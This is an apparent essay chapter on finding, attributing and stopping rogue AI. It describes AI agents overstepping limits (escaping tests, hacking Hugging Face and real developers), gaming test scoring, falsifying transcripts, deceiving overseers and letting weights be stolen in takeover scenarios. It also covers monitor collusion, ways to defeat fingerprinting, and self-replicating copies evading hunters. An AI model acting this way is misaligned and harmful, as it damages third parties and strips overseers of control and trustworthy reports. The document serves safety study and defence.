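Developers also use monitors to review the work of AI agents and to look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. They generally describe these monitors as imperfect and use them alongside other safeguards, because a monitor can miss an attack or misread what a model is doing. The monitors also depend on access to the developer's own systems, so they are more like the Minds watching their own habitats than a gatekeeper watching the world. If a thief runs a stolen model in the cold store, the developer's monitors have no reasoning,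 conversations or internal activity to examine.

### Trusting the watcher

Losing control of an AI that can watch every computer would itself be dangerous. A rogue could take it over, or it might have goals that its builders failed to notice. In *Excession*, an alien object takes over a ship, and the only warning depends on whether a drone the ship built can escape with the news. The inhibitions that Goertzel would build into the Nanny are meant to keep it from going wrong, but somebody would have to verify that they worked before giving it access to the world's surveillance systems.

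One reply is that several watchers could check one another. Bostrom suggests something similar for his scheme. The system could operate only with permission from several independent parties, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. This would protect against one corrupt official or one faulty AI. It would also slow the system, and the parties would have to be truly independent, because three copies of the same model might all miss the same rogue or all help it.

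In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) studied how to use a monitor that might collude with the AI it was monitoring. They had GPT-4 write programs, some of which contained hidden flaws, and used another copy of GPT-4 to review them. To discourage the reviewer from colluding, they could mix in programs they had sabotaged themselves. They would then catch a reviewer that failed to flag those programs. The same idea could work for a network of monitors if the organisers occasionally ran a harmless imitation of a rogue AI and checked which monitors reported it.

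A 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project explores what might happen when powerful AIs have to judge one another. It keeps the fictional company OpenBrain from *AI 2027* but gives it close American competitors. OpenBrain's Agent-4 does much of the company's security work, but it has developed goals of its own and wants its weights stolen. When Chinese hackers next try to steal a model, Agent-4 lets them take its weights and covers their tracks, so the theft goes undetected.

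After a whistleblower reveals researchers' suspicions about Agent-4, the US president orders it and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Each receives the other's complete memories and activity logs. In a week, they devise and run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already removed the clearest evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to everything suspicious about Elara-3, so human experts can't be sure which model to believe.

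The president shuts down Agent-4 in America anyway, judging it more likely than not to be dangerous. The mutual check has therefore helped, but the copy in China survives long enough to spread to cloud providers and cryptocurrency-mining farms around the world. Agent-4 then publishes its weights, and more than a dozen countries choose to run it.

In the end, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the leading Chinese model, have gained control of weapons, and they secretly propose to Elara-3 a deal to divide the universe beyond Earth. Deep-2 would get half, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 would manage the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts it as the least bad choice. Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell their host governments only about the accompanying arms-control treaty. All three AIs then help design a new AI, Consensus-1, that will enforce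 both the treaty and the secret deal.

Having several watchers doesn't guarantee that they will keep opposing one another. Elara-3 is honest with its government throughout but still recommends a settlement, because the alternative might be a devastating war. Countries that trust Consensus-1 as a neutral enforcer don't know what its designers have agreed.

Even with Consensus-1, enforcement relies on ordinary evidence at first, because the AI needs special chips that take most of a year to produce. Until then, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing, inspectors visit the remaining data centres, and intelligence agencies search for undeclared ones. They can only hope that less than 5% of the world's AI chips remain hidden.

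## Working out that an AI is responsible, and which one

A government that shuts down most of the world's AI computing already knows it is looking for AIs. More often, the first sign of a rogue AI would be harm that anyone might have caused, such as a power cut or an emptied bank account. Investigators would then have to work out who or what was responsible, a problem most stories skip. Vernor Vinge built much of an earlier novella, *True Names* (1981), around this problem, and his characters reach the wrong answer.

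### The Mailman's slow replies

The novella follows hackers who call themselves warlocks and meet in a shared virtual world, the Other Plane. They hide their real names because anyone who learns one can blackmail or kill its owner. The US government discovers that the warlock Mr. Slippery is Roger Pollack, a novelist in Arcata, California. It forces him to investigate the Mailman, a newcomer whom officials suspect of subverting databases and networks on a huge scale. The Mailman recruits other warlocks by promising them power in the physical world, and takes credit for a revolution in Venezuela.

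Pollack and another warlock, Erythrina, have two main clues. The Mailman communicates only in writing and reacts to events only after a long delay. They begin to suspect that an extraterrestrial invader is taking over Earth's computers from a distance. Distance could explain the delay. If a radio signal took an hour to make the round trip, the other party could be 540 million kilometres away, nearly as far as Jupiter at its closest.

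The Mailman is an AI that the National Security Agency developed to protect government systems. Somebody left it running by mistake, and it slowly grew more powerful. It couldn't imitate a person convincingly in live conversation, so it sent written messages and took as long as it needed to write them.

The warlocks mistake the maximum possible distance for the actual distance. As with location checks on chips, the time a reply takes shows only how far away the sender could be, so a slow reply can still come from nearby. A better clue is their discovery that DON.MAC, one of the Mailman's recruits, is a program simulating a personality. That points towards an AI, though an alien with good software could also have made such a program.

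They fight the Mailman without knowing what it is. With the government's permission, they take control of vast amounts of computing power and destroy the many copies of its program. The battle disrupts so many systems that it causes a worldwide depression. Ten weeks later, Pollack hears that the Mailman may have survived and visits Erythrina in person. She is Debbie Charteris, an elderly former military programmer, and she tells him about the abandoned project. Identifying the Mailman required knowing what somebody had built years before, which nobody could have worked out from the timing of the messages.

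### One attack, three suspects

Pollack and Erythrina would have fought the Mailman whatever it was, but a government might respond completely differently depending on whom it blamed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, that tested this.

In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

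In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the equipment that runs water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

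The players' preferred response changed with the suspect:

| Suspect | Response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading |

The players thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China to help secure the world's networks. If it wrongly blamed China for a rogue AI's attack, it might start a war with the country whose help it most needed.

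Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack the AI but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, a last resort that RAND has studied separately. Players also wanted to know whether an attack by an AI was deliberate or an accident, since they could know that an AI was responsible without knowing whether somebody had sent it.

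The organisers told the players who the culprit was, so the exercise doesn't show how long attribution would take. The players thought one likely obstacle was the government's limited access to information about the AI's behaviour, which it would need to get from whoever owned or ran the affected networks.

### Two companies investigate the same intruder

A real attack in July 2026 showed how much depends on those owners. Agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

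Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring software uses a language model to separate real threats from the daily noise in its security records, and several signals together exposed the intrusion. Staff then had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days.

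By 16 July, Hugging Face was confident that an autonomous AI system had run the attack from start to finish. The intruder had carried out many thousands of actions from a large number of short-lived computing environments. Hugging Face still didn't know which model had run the attack, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
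|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents enter its live systems; the company cuts off their access | Tests are under way |
| 16 | Announces the attack | |
| 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | | An alert reveals unusual activity in its research systems |
| 20 | Confirms that evidence from the two investigations matches | Finds stolen Hugging Face credentials and tells the company |
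| 21 | | Publicly admits that its models were involved |

OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. Its investigators found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Willison recounts that the investigators asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server and the account where the agents had stored their files.

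That was nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. James's figure of ten days fits the public announcement better. Either way, OpenAI could have started looking much earlier. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to suspicious activity in the same series of tests, and they decided not to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had compromised part of the research environment. They took it offline, repaired it and resumed the tests two days later.

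Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company had signals and working sensors, but the people leading the response on 5 July didn't understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered.

### Stopping the agents

Hugging Face did not need to know which model was attacking in order to shut it out. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents lost their access on 13 July, a week before the companies compared evidence. But the agents kept attacking OpenAI's systems, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster.

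OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after that day's alert. It removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used to exchange messages. By 23 July, staff reported they had shut down every job using the family of models mainly responsible. They then found another version from the same family still running, and shut it down on 29 July. Although OpenAI had full authority over its own computers, it took nine days after identifying the models responsible to shut down the last version it knew of.

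Dubach argues that 17,600 agent actions "do not make a rogue AI". OpenAI owned the models and could stop them, so they never fully met the strict definition. But between 8 July, when the agents got out, and 19 July, OpenAI didn't use that control because it didn't know what they were doing. The agents are best treated as a borderline case.

### Numbers and motives

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

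Most were copies of a model that OpenAI used only for internal research. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions, but the investigators found that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they got them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that none of this improved their scores. It also reports that 93% of the test questions the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly.

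Hugging Face could not have discovered the intruder's motive from its own evidence, because stolen credentials and copied data would look much the same whether the intruder was a spy, a thief or a program trying to pass a test. The investigators could establish the motive only because OpenAI had kept the agents' reasoning.

Agents had falsified some of what those records showed in about 7% of the transcripts, although METR saw only small-scale examples. Greenblatt adds that the investigators did not see agents successfully alter the original logs. The investigators also needed AI tools to read so much material, and those tools were often unreliable. Some communications were missing too, so the totals of 1,200 and 700 are estimates.

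### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, identified the models behind a similar incident the same day it noticed something wrong. During a cybersecurity test, agents had targeted real people and organisations, using internet access that AISI had deliberately given them.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test computer through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. The testers began reviewing the agent's work within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a public software project. They ended every test run and isolated the computers within an hour of the alert.

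AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The testers could easily tell which model took each action because they had chosen the model for each run and recorded what it did.

The response took an hour, but the agents had been active for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, and only its general security system detected the traffic. AISI has since searched about 40,000 older records for cases it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

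The agent had invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. A human reviewer rejected the code anyway, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. Both protected themselves by judging the code, without having to identify its author.

### Intrusions that the victims never noticed

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own past cybersecurity tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. The earliest cases dated from April, about three months before. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic was able to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

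A later, wider search used Claude to review 9.2 million records that a simpler scan had flagged. Anthropic says the search confirmed four incidents in all and found no others as serious. For the two organisations that had noticed nothing, the investigation began with Anthropic's records. If Anthropic had not looked, they might never have known they had been attacked.

### Identifiers for AI agents

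Attribution could be faster if AI agents identified themselves. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information such as its maker, its operator and any earlier incidents involving it. A shop or bank dealing with the agent could check the identifier and report it if something went wrong.

To prevent forgery, the company that runs the agent can sign each request with a secret key, and the website can check the signature against a public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. A website that receives a signed request knows which company's service sent it, but needs that company's records to identify the customer.

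This would help with accidents and with customers who misuse a lawful service, but an agent trying to avoid detection would leave the signature off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's login credentials, so any identity they presented would have pointed to an innocent user.

Websites could refuse every visitor without an identifier, but most human visitors don't have one either. Requiring people to prove they are human would make anonymous browsing much harder. A more realistic rule would apply only to risky actions, such as renting a large number of chips or changing software that many people use.

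### Searching developers' logs

The Hugging Face case suggests an easier improvement. The victim and the developer each had part of the evidence, and the match became obvious once they compared credentials. Soon after an attack, a victim could send the main AI companies a list of stolen credentials, internet addresses and account names, and each company could search its logs for them. If Hugging Face had done this on 14 July and OpenAI had searched the right records, they might have identified the agents almost a week earlier.

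A useful log would show which version of the model was running, what instructions it received, what it did and which outside computers it contacted. Developers would also need to store the log where the agents could not alter it. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve activity records would help after an incident only if the company had recorded that information.

Sharing logs also carries risks. Logs contain customers' private conversations, and a company could send a false list of credentials to learn about a competitor's users. A company can reduce both risks by searching its own logs and reporting only whether it found a match, but the victim then has to trust it to search properly and admit what it finds. The Decoder reports that METR thinks independent investigators need deep access, and that a full inquiry into the causes could take weeks or months. A search for matching credentials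 would be much quicker.

### Fingerprints in models

If investigators can question a suspicious AI or seize its weights, they may be able to tell which known model it came from. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) distinguished 42 versions of language models with more than 95% accuracy by asking eight carefully chosen questions. This would be useful if a criminal were selling access to a stolen model, but an AI breaking into a computer network has no reason to answer questions.

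A developer can also plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it, by training it to give a particular reply to a secret phrase that ordinary users would never type. Suppose an unrelated model had a one in a thousand chance of giving each expected reply, independently of the others. If a suspect model gave the expected replies to five such phrases, the chance of a coincidence would be one in a thousand trillion.

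Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this method on 11 models in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* and found that the fingerprints could survive further training. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 fingerprints in one model with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably less useful. These fingerprints also survived ordinary further training. With thousands of fingerprints, the developer can reveal a few in each investigation and keep the rest secret.

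Investigators who have seized a weights file can compare it directly with the original. If nobody has changed the file, a standard checksum will match exactly. Changing even one weight changes the checksum, so a modified model requires a comparison that tolerates small differences. One measure treats the two sets of weights as long lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

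The top line multiplies each weight by its counterpart and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the overall size of the weights. Identical models score 1, while models trained separately from different random starting points score close to 0. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model still scores close to 1 against the original.

A thief can defeat this test by rearranging the network's processing units and their connections. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead gave two models the same text and measured the similarity of their internal activity, a measure that rearrangement doesn't affect. One model descended from Llama 2 still scored above 0.99 out of 1 for similarity to it after further training on 700 billion tokens, more than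 a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

These results are encouraging, but ordinary further training isn't designed to remove a fingerprint. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) acted as a dishonest operator and defeated ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the models useful. A match therefore shows that a model is related to a known one, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because somebody could have removed the fingerprint.

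Distillation is harder to trace. Comparing weights directly would find no match because the new model has its own, and a planted fingerprint would probably not carry over because nobody would have asked the secret questions during distillation. Some distilled models identify themselves by the name of the model they copied, but this is weak evidence because a model can also pick up the name from text on the internet.

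### When no developer has the logs

The 2026 cases were traceable largely because OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic had records of what their agents did. If a stolen model ran on the twelve servers in the cold store, the company that made it would have no such records. The thieves could keep their own logs, but they would have a strong reason to delete them.

Suppose the stolen model attacked a hospital. If the hospital's records showed the speed and number of the intruder's actions, investigators might reasonably conclude that an AI was responsible. They could then ask every major developer to search its logs. If none found a match, a stolen, open-weight or secretly built model would become more likely. But this reasoning depends on the quality of the searches. OpenAI would probably have told an investigator that it knew of no connection on 17 July, the day it contacted Hugging Face as a worried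 customer.

Investigators would have to rely instead on evidence from outside the model, such as payments for rented servers, internet providers' connection records, or the electricity used by the cold store. Criminals often route attacks through other people's computers, so the first address investigators found might belong to another victim.

Fingerprinting could confirm that the servers held the stolen model, but only after police had reached them. It could not identify a secretly built model with no known ancestor, and a match with an open-weight model would leave everyone who had downloaded it under suspicion. In these cases, investigators would have to find the computers before they could work out what was running on them.

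## Hunting running copies and cutting their network or power

An enforcer who finds one computer running a rogue AI still has to deal with any copies on other machines. The enforcer can try to remove copies faster than new ones appear, or cut off the network or electricity they need. Programmers have been hunting programs across networks since the early 1970s, and novelists began writing about the idea almost immediately.

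### Creeper, P-1 and the Xerox worm

In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the research company BBN, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. On each machine it printed "I'm the creeper, catch me if you can". Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that copied itself instead of moving, and Reaper, a program that travelled the network and deleted Creeper. Creeper was easy to find and remove because it displayed a message and was not designed to hide or resist deletion.

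John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) imagines a much tougher program. Its hero, Nick Haflinger, a fugitive from the government, writes "tapeworms" that live in the national data network. One is detectable by its size, which has passed a billion bits (125 megabytes, enormous in 1975) and is still growing. Erasing part of such a worm doesn't stop it, because it fetches a duplicate of the missing part from another computer. One character says that nobody can kill it "short of demolishing the net".

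In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo, writes a program that breaks into other computers and learns from its failures. The university catches an early version and expels him. He rents time on commercial computers, teaches the program to avoid detection and releases it again. When it starts to spread, he sends a killer program after it. His program stops answering him, so he assumes it is dead, but it has only gone quiet and contacts him about three years later.

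*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a working version of Brunner's idea at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. The centre had more than 100 networked computers, many of them idle at night. A worm queried other machines to find idle ones and loaded copies of itself onto them. If one copy disappeared, the others loaded a replacement onto another idle machine.

One night the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines, and the next morning they found dozens of computers crashed. They suspected that a corrupted copy was crashing each machine the worm recruited, so the worm kept searching for more. Restarting a computer only made it available to the worm again. Nobody could tell which machines were still running the worm, and some machines were in locked rooms. But the researchers had built in an emergency stop, a message that made every copy quit.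 They broadcast it and the worm stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

They later wrote a "worm watcher", which monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew beyond a set limit. The worms were also visible in the network's traffic, because each copy tried addresses in numerical order, which formed a staircase pattern on a chart of which machines were contacting which. Both are good ways to detect worms, but the emergency stop worked only because the worms obeyed it. An AI trying to survive would ignore the stop message or remove the code that responds to it.

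### Two hunts on the open internet

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a worm with no emergency stop. The worm reached some 6,000 machines within hours, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. Administrators noticed it because a bug made it overload its hosts until they stopped working. Without the bug, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Morris briefly considered sending a second worm to stop the first.

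Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and circulated fixes over the next few days. But many sites had disconnected from the network to keep the worm out, so the fixes were slow to reach them.

In a more recent hunt, in August 2023, the FBI and European police forces took over Qakbot, a botnet (a large group of hijacked computers controlled by the same criminals). Qakbot had infected more than 700,000 computers, including over 200,000 in the United States. Agents redirected the infected machines to their own server, which sent the machines a program to uninstall the malware. The US Justice Department also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The department announced no arrests, and by December Microsoft had spotted a new Qakbot campaign.

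The FBI could clean so many computers at once because they all took instructions from a few servers. Copies of a rogue AI might not depend on central servers, and the hunters would then have to find every machine separately.

### How fast the hunters have to work

Suppose that running copies produce new ones at a rate *g* and defenders remove them at a rate *r*. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after a time *t* is

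N = N₀ × e^((g − r) × t)

where e is about 2.718. The number falls only if *r* is larger than *g*.

If 1,000 copies are running, with *g* at 0.2 a day and *r* at 0.3, the number falls by about 10% a day, to 50 after a month and to one after 69 days. If defenders can see only 60% of the copies at any moment, and remove those at the same rate, *r* for the whole population drops to 0.18 and the number grows by about 2% a day. With these rates, the number grows if the AI keeps more than a third of its copies hidden.

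That calculation assumes copies move in and out of view. The defenders do worse if some copies stay hidden and produce others that also stay hidden. The next table starts with 990 visible copies and ten hidden ones, and uses the original rates.

| Day | Visible copies | Hidden copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 364 | 74 | 438 |
| 20 | 134 | 546 | 680 |
| 30 | 49 | 4,034 | 4,083 |

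By day 30 the defenders could report that they had removed 95% of the copies they knew about, while the actual number of copies had quadrupled. Burgess makes the same mistake when he takes P-1's silence as proof that his killer program has worked.

In practice, the AI's spread would eventually slow as it ran out of machines it could break into. Defenders can make this happen sooner by fixing the flaws it uses. They also have to fix those flaws on the machines they clean, or the AI will return, as the Xerox worm did.

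Speed is the other difficulty. In Air and colleagues' test, one copy became four in under three hours, so the number doubled at least every hour and a half. At that pace, defenders would have to remove each copy within about two hours and ten minutes of its appearing, on average, just to stop the total from rising. An AI on the open internet would probably spread more slowly, but defenders who held a meeting before acting would already be behind when they started.

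A hunt also can't finish while copies are still escaping from the source. With *g* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.3, five escapes a day would keep the number of running copies at about 50 indefinitely (5 ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)).

### EleutherAI's model of a similar contest

EleutherAI, a research group, published a more detailed model of a related problem in 2026. It deals with the work AIs do in building their successors, and doesn't include escaped copies. Some of this work is cooperative and makes later systems easier to oversee and correct. The rest is uncooperative and makes later systems harder to oversee and more likely to pass on the same behaviour. Uncooperative work therefore reproduces itself, much as a worm does. More of it arises by accident when cooperative developers make mistakes, which the researchers call leakage. In simplified form,

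new uncooperative work = (1 − share fixed) × (leakage + reproduction)

The "share fixed" is smaller than the share detected, because developers may know about a problem for some time before they correct it. It also falls if uncooperative AIs get better at avoiding detection.

With the researchers' central estimates, uncooperative work starts at 5% of the total and settles at about 25%. They treat anything over 10% as high risk, though they admit that the exact line is somewhat arbitrary. Any one of three changes would bring the figure to just under 10%:

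- half as much leakage
- uncooperative systems that reproduce about 30% less effectively
- detection and repair that work three to six times better.

Halving the number of new problems therefore helps about as much as making the search for existing ones several times better. If the same is true of escaped AIs, a developer that discovers an escape should fix the weakness that allowed it before assigning most of its staff to the search.

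For every future in which the model shows control holding, there is another in which control fails even though the observed misbehaviour looks almost the same, so apparent success doesn't guarantee control. EleutherAI acknowledges that these results depend on uncertain inputs. The model treats all misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, which isn't true today, and the estimates of leakage and evasion rest on weak evidence.

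### Four imagined escapes

Forecasters and short-story writers have imagined hunts for programs far more capable than the Xerox worm. In Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an AI called Clippy escapes from a large technology company overnight. It copies about 50 terabytes of weights to an outside server without setting off the company's alarms, because the staff no longer think of 50 terabytes as a lot. Clippy doesn't know this. It reasons that hunters may already be looking for its only copy and that spreading quickly is safer than hiding, which makes it more dangerous even though no hunt has begun.

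Clippy steals cryptocurrency, rents computing power, and then releases a worm that uses a flaw in Linux to take over about a billion devices. Researchers soon notice the worm but don't realise that it is an AI. A government laboratory's own AI, LevAIthan, comes closer to detecting Clippy. It finds strange patterns in financial markets and social media and tells its managers to act. They don't have the authority, so they rerun the analysis to make sure. Before they finish, Clippy sends drones and bomb threats to the site, which set off its emergency systems and cut LevAIthan's power and connections.

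Investigators finally link the hacking to the unusual demand for cloud computing, take apart the software on one infected machine and understand what they are facing. The next day, governments and companies begin shutting down parts of the internet. Law-abiding companies go offline, which causes a recession, while thousands of independent networks keep running. Some governments treat the shutdown as an act of war and work to break through it, and Clippy, the rogue AI, ends up better off.

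The story describes what each observer can see with unusual care, but the speed of events is less convincing. Clippy needs one flaw that gives it access to a billion sufficiently powerful devices, and a new training method that reduces decades of work to days. Without the new training method, even a late response would have had a chance.

In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (2025), nobody notices when a model called U3 escapes from an insecure cloud server where its developer is running it. The escaped copies work with the original, which still seems to be serving the company. U3 stirs up conflict between the United States and China and later releases engineered diseases in 30 cities. By the time people have an obvious reason to hunt for U3, they have few means left to do it.

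In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, a story from December 2023, the defenders start with much better luck. The head of Google DeepMind announces that the company's most advanced model escaped over the weekend and is running without permission in at least seven of Google's data centres, and possibly elsewhere. DeepMind drops its other work to disable it. Within days the AI, which calls itself ALICE, is stealing money, threatening people into delivering raw materials and attacking infrastructure. About a week after the first reports, the US government creates a new institute to respond. Its director is still being briefed when ALICE telephones the president.

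The story doesn't explain how DeepMind discovered the escape or counted the seven data centres, or why Google can't switch off its own buildings. In the comments, one reader asked about the buildings, and another suggested that the authorities had already lost control on the ground. If ALICE had not yet left Google, shutting down the seven sites might have stopped it.

In the future Samuel Hammond imagines in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), several fairly weak AIs leak onto the internet between 2024 and 2027 and infect computers with intelligent malware that reminds security experts of the Morris worm. Nobody eradicates them. Governments rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications, websites restrict access to keep out bots, and people move their conversations to private channels that check whether users are human. By the 2040s the open web is full of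 intelligent malware, and network companies refuse to carry traffic from people or programs they haven't vetted.

Hammond's response lowers *g* instead of raising *r*, by giving the malware fewer places to go. It is the most successful of the four responses, although it gradually divides the internet into guarded sections. It also faces the weakest opponents, and a more capable AI might get itself vetted under a false identity.

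### Programs that hunt or crowd out the rogue

Another reader of the ALICE story proposed setting off several nuclear weapons in space to wreck the world's electronics. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three of these options: releasing other programs against the AI, shutting down the internet, and using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse.

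The study assumes an extreme case in which the rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, it can survive without people to maintain its machines, and the authorities have already established that it is an imminent threat to humanity or to the US government. Vermeer chose options that might work worldwide and that the United States could attempt quickly and alone.

The first option includes two kinds of program. One is "digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist. These programs would spread from computer to computer and fill each one with useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI less processing power. They would need to break into machines at least as well as the AI does, and to change themselves fast enough to survive its attempts to delete them. Ideally they would also have an off switch, but the AI might find and use it. The vermin would also take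 processing power from the computers' owners, which could disable a hospital's systems.

A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue and remove them, like a far more capable Reaper. It would have to be good at hacking, able to defeat an opponent that adapts, and still under human control. Vermeer doubts that it could both defeat such an opponent and stay under control, because the restrictions needed to control it might also make it too weak to win. But its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into. That could be a decisive advantage if the better-equipped AI usually wins.

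An unknown programmer tried a crude version of this in August 2003 by releasing Welchia, a worm that entered computers through the same flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including Air Canada's check-in system. A hunter clever enough to outwit a rogue AI could do much more damage than this simple worm if its makers had misjudged it.

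### Shutting down the internet

A worldwide shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to carry it out, none of which would remove any copies.

The first interferes with routing, the system through which separately owned networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest international carriers withdrew this information together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would need to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the disruption and might automatically reverse it. A capable AI could also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

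Another approach is to disable the domain name system, which translates a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government would have fewer people to persuade. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The AI could also avoid the problem by using numerical addresses, since names exist mainly for people's convenience.

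The last method is to disconnect the physical links. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. A complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private networks and satellites would still carry some data. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in any useful amount of time.

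Even a partial shutdown of the internet would do enormous harm, because banks, emergency services, power companies and armed forces all depend on it. The people hunting the AI would lose the internet too, and would have to organise their work another way. This happened on a smaller scale with the Morris worm, when sites that had disconnected could not receive the repairs.

In their account of the Xerox experiments, Shoch and Hupp describe a worm with two copies at opposite ends of a network cable. If someone disconnects the middle, each copy registers the other as lost and starts a replacement, so there are four copies when the connection returns. A rogue AI that maintained a set number of copies for safety might respond to a shutdown in the same way, if it could still reach suitable machines on its own side of the break.

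### Nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and can damage connected equipment. The United States could in principle use such a pulse against the computers and power lines an AI needs, on any continent and at short notice.

The strongest effects cover a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would expose about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, to more than three-quarters of the maximum field strength. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

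15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

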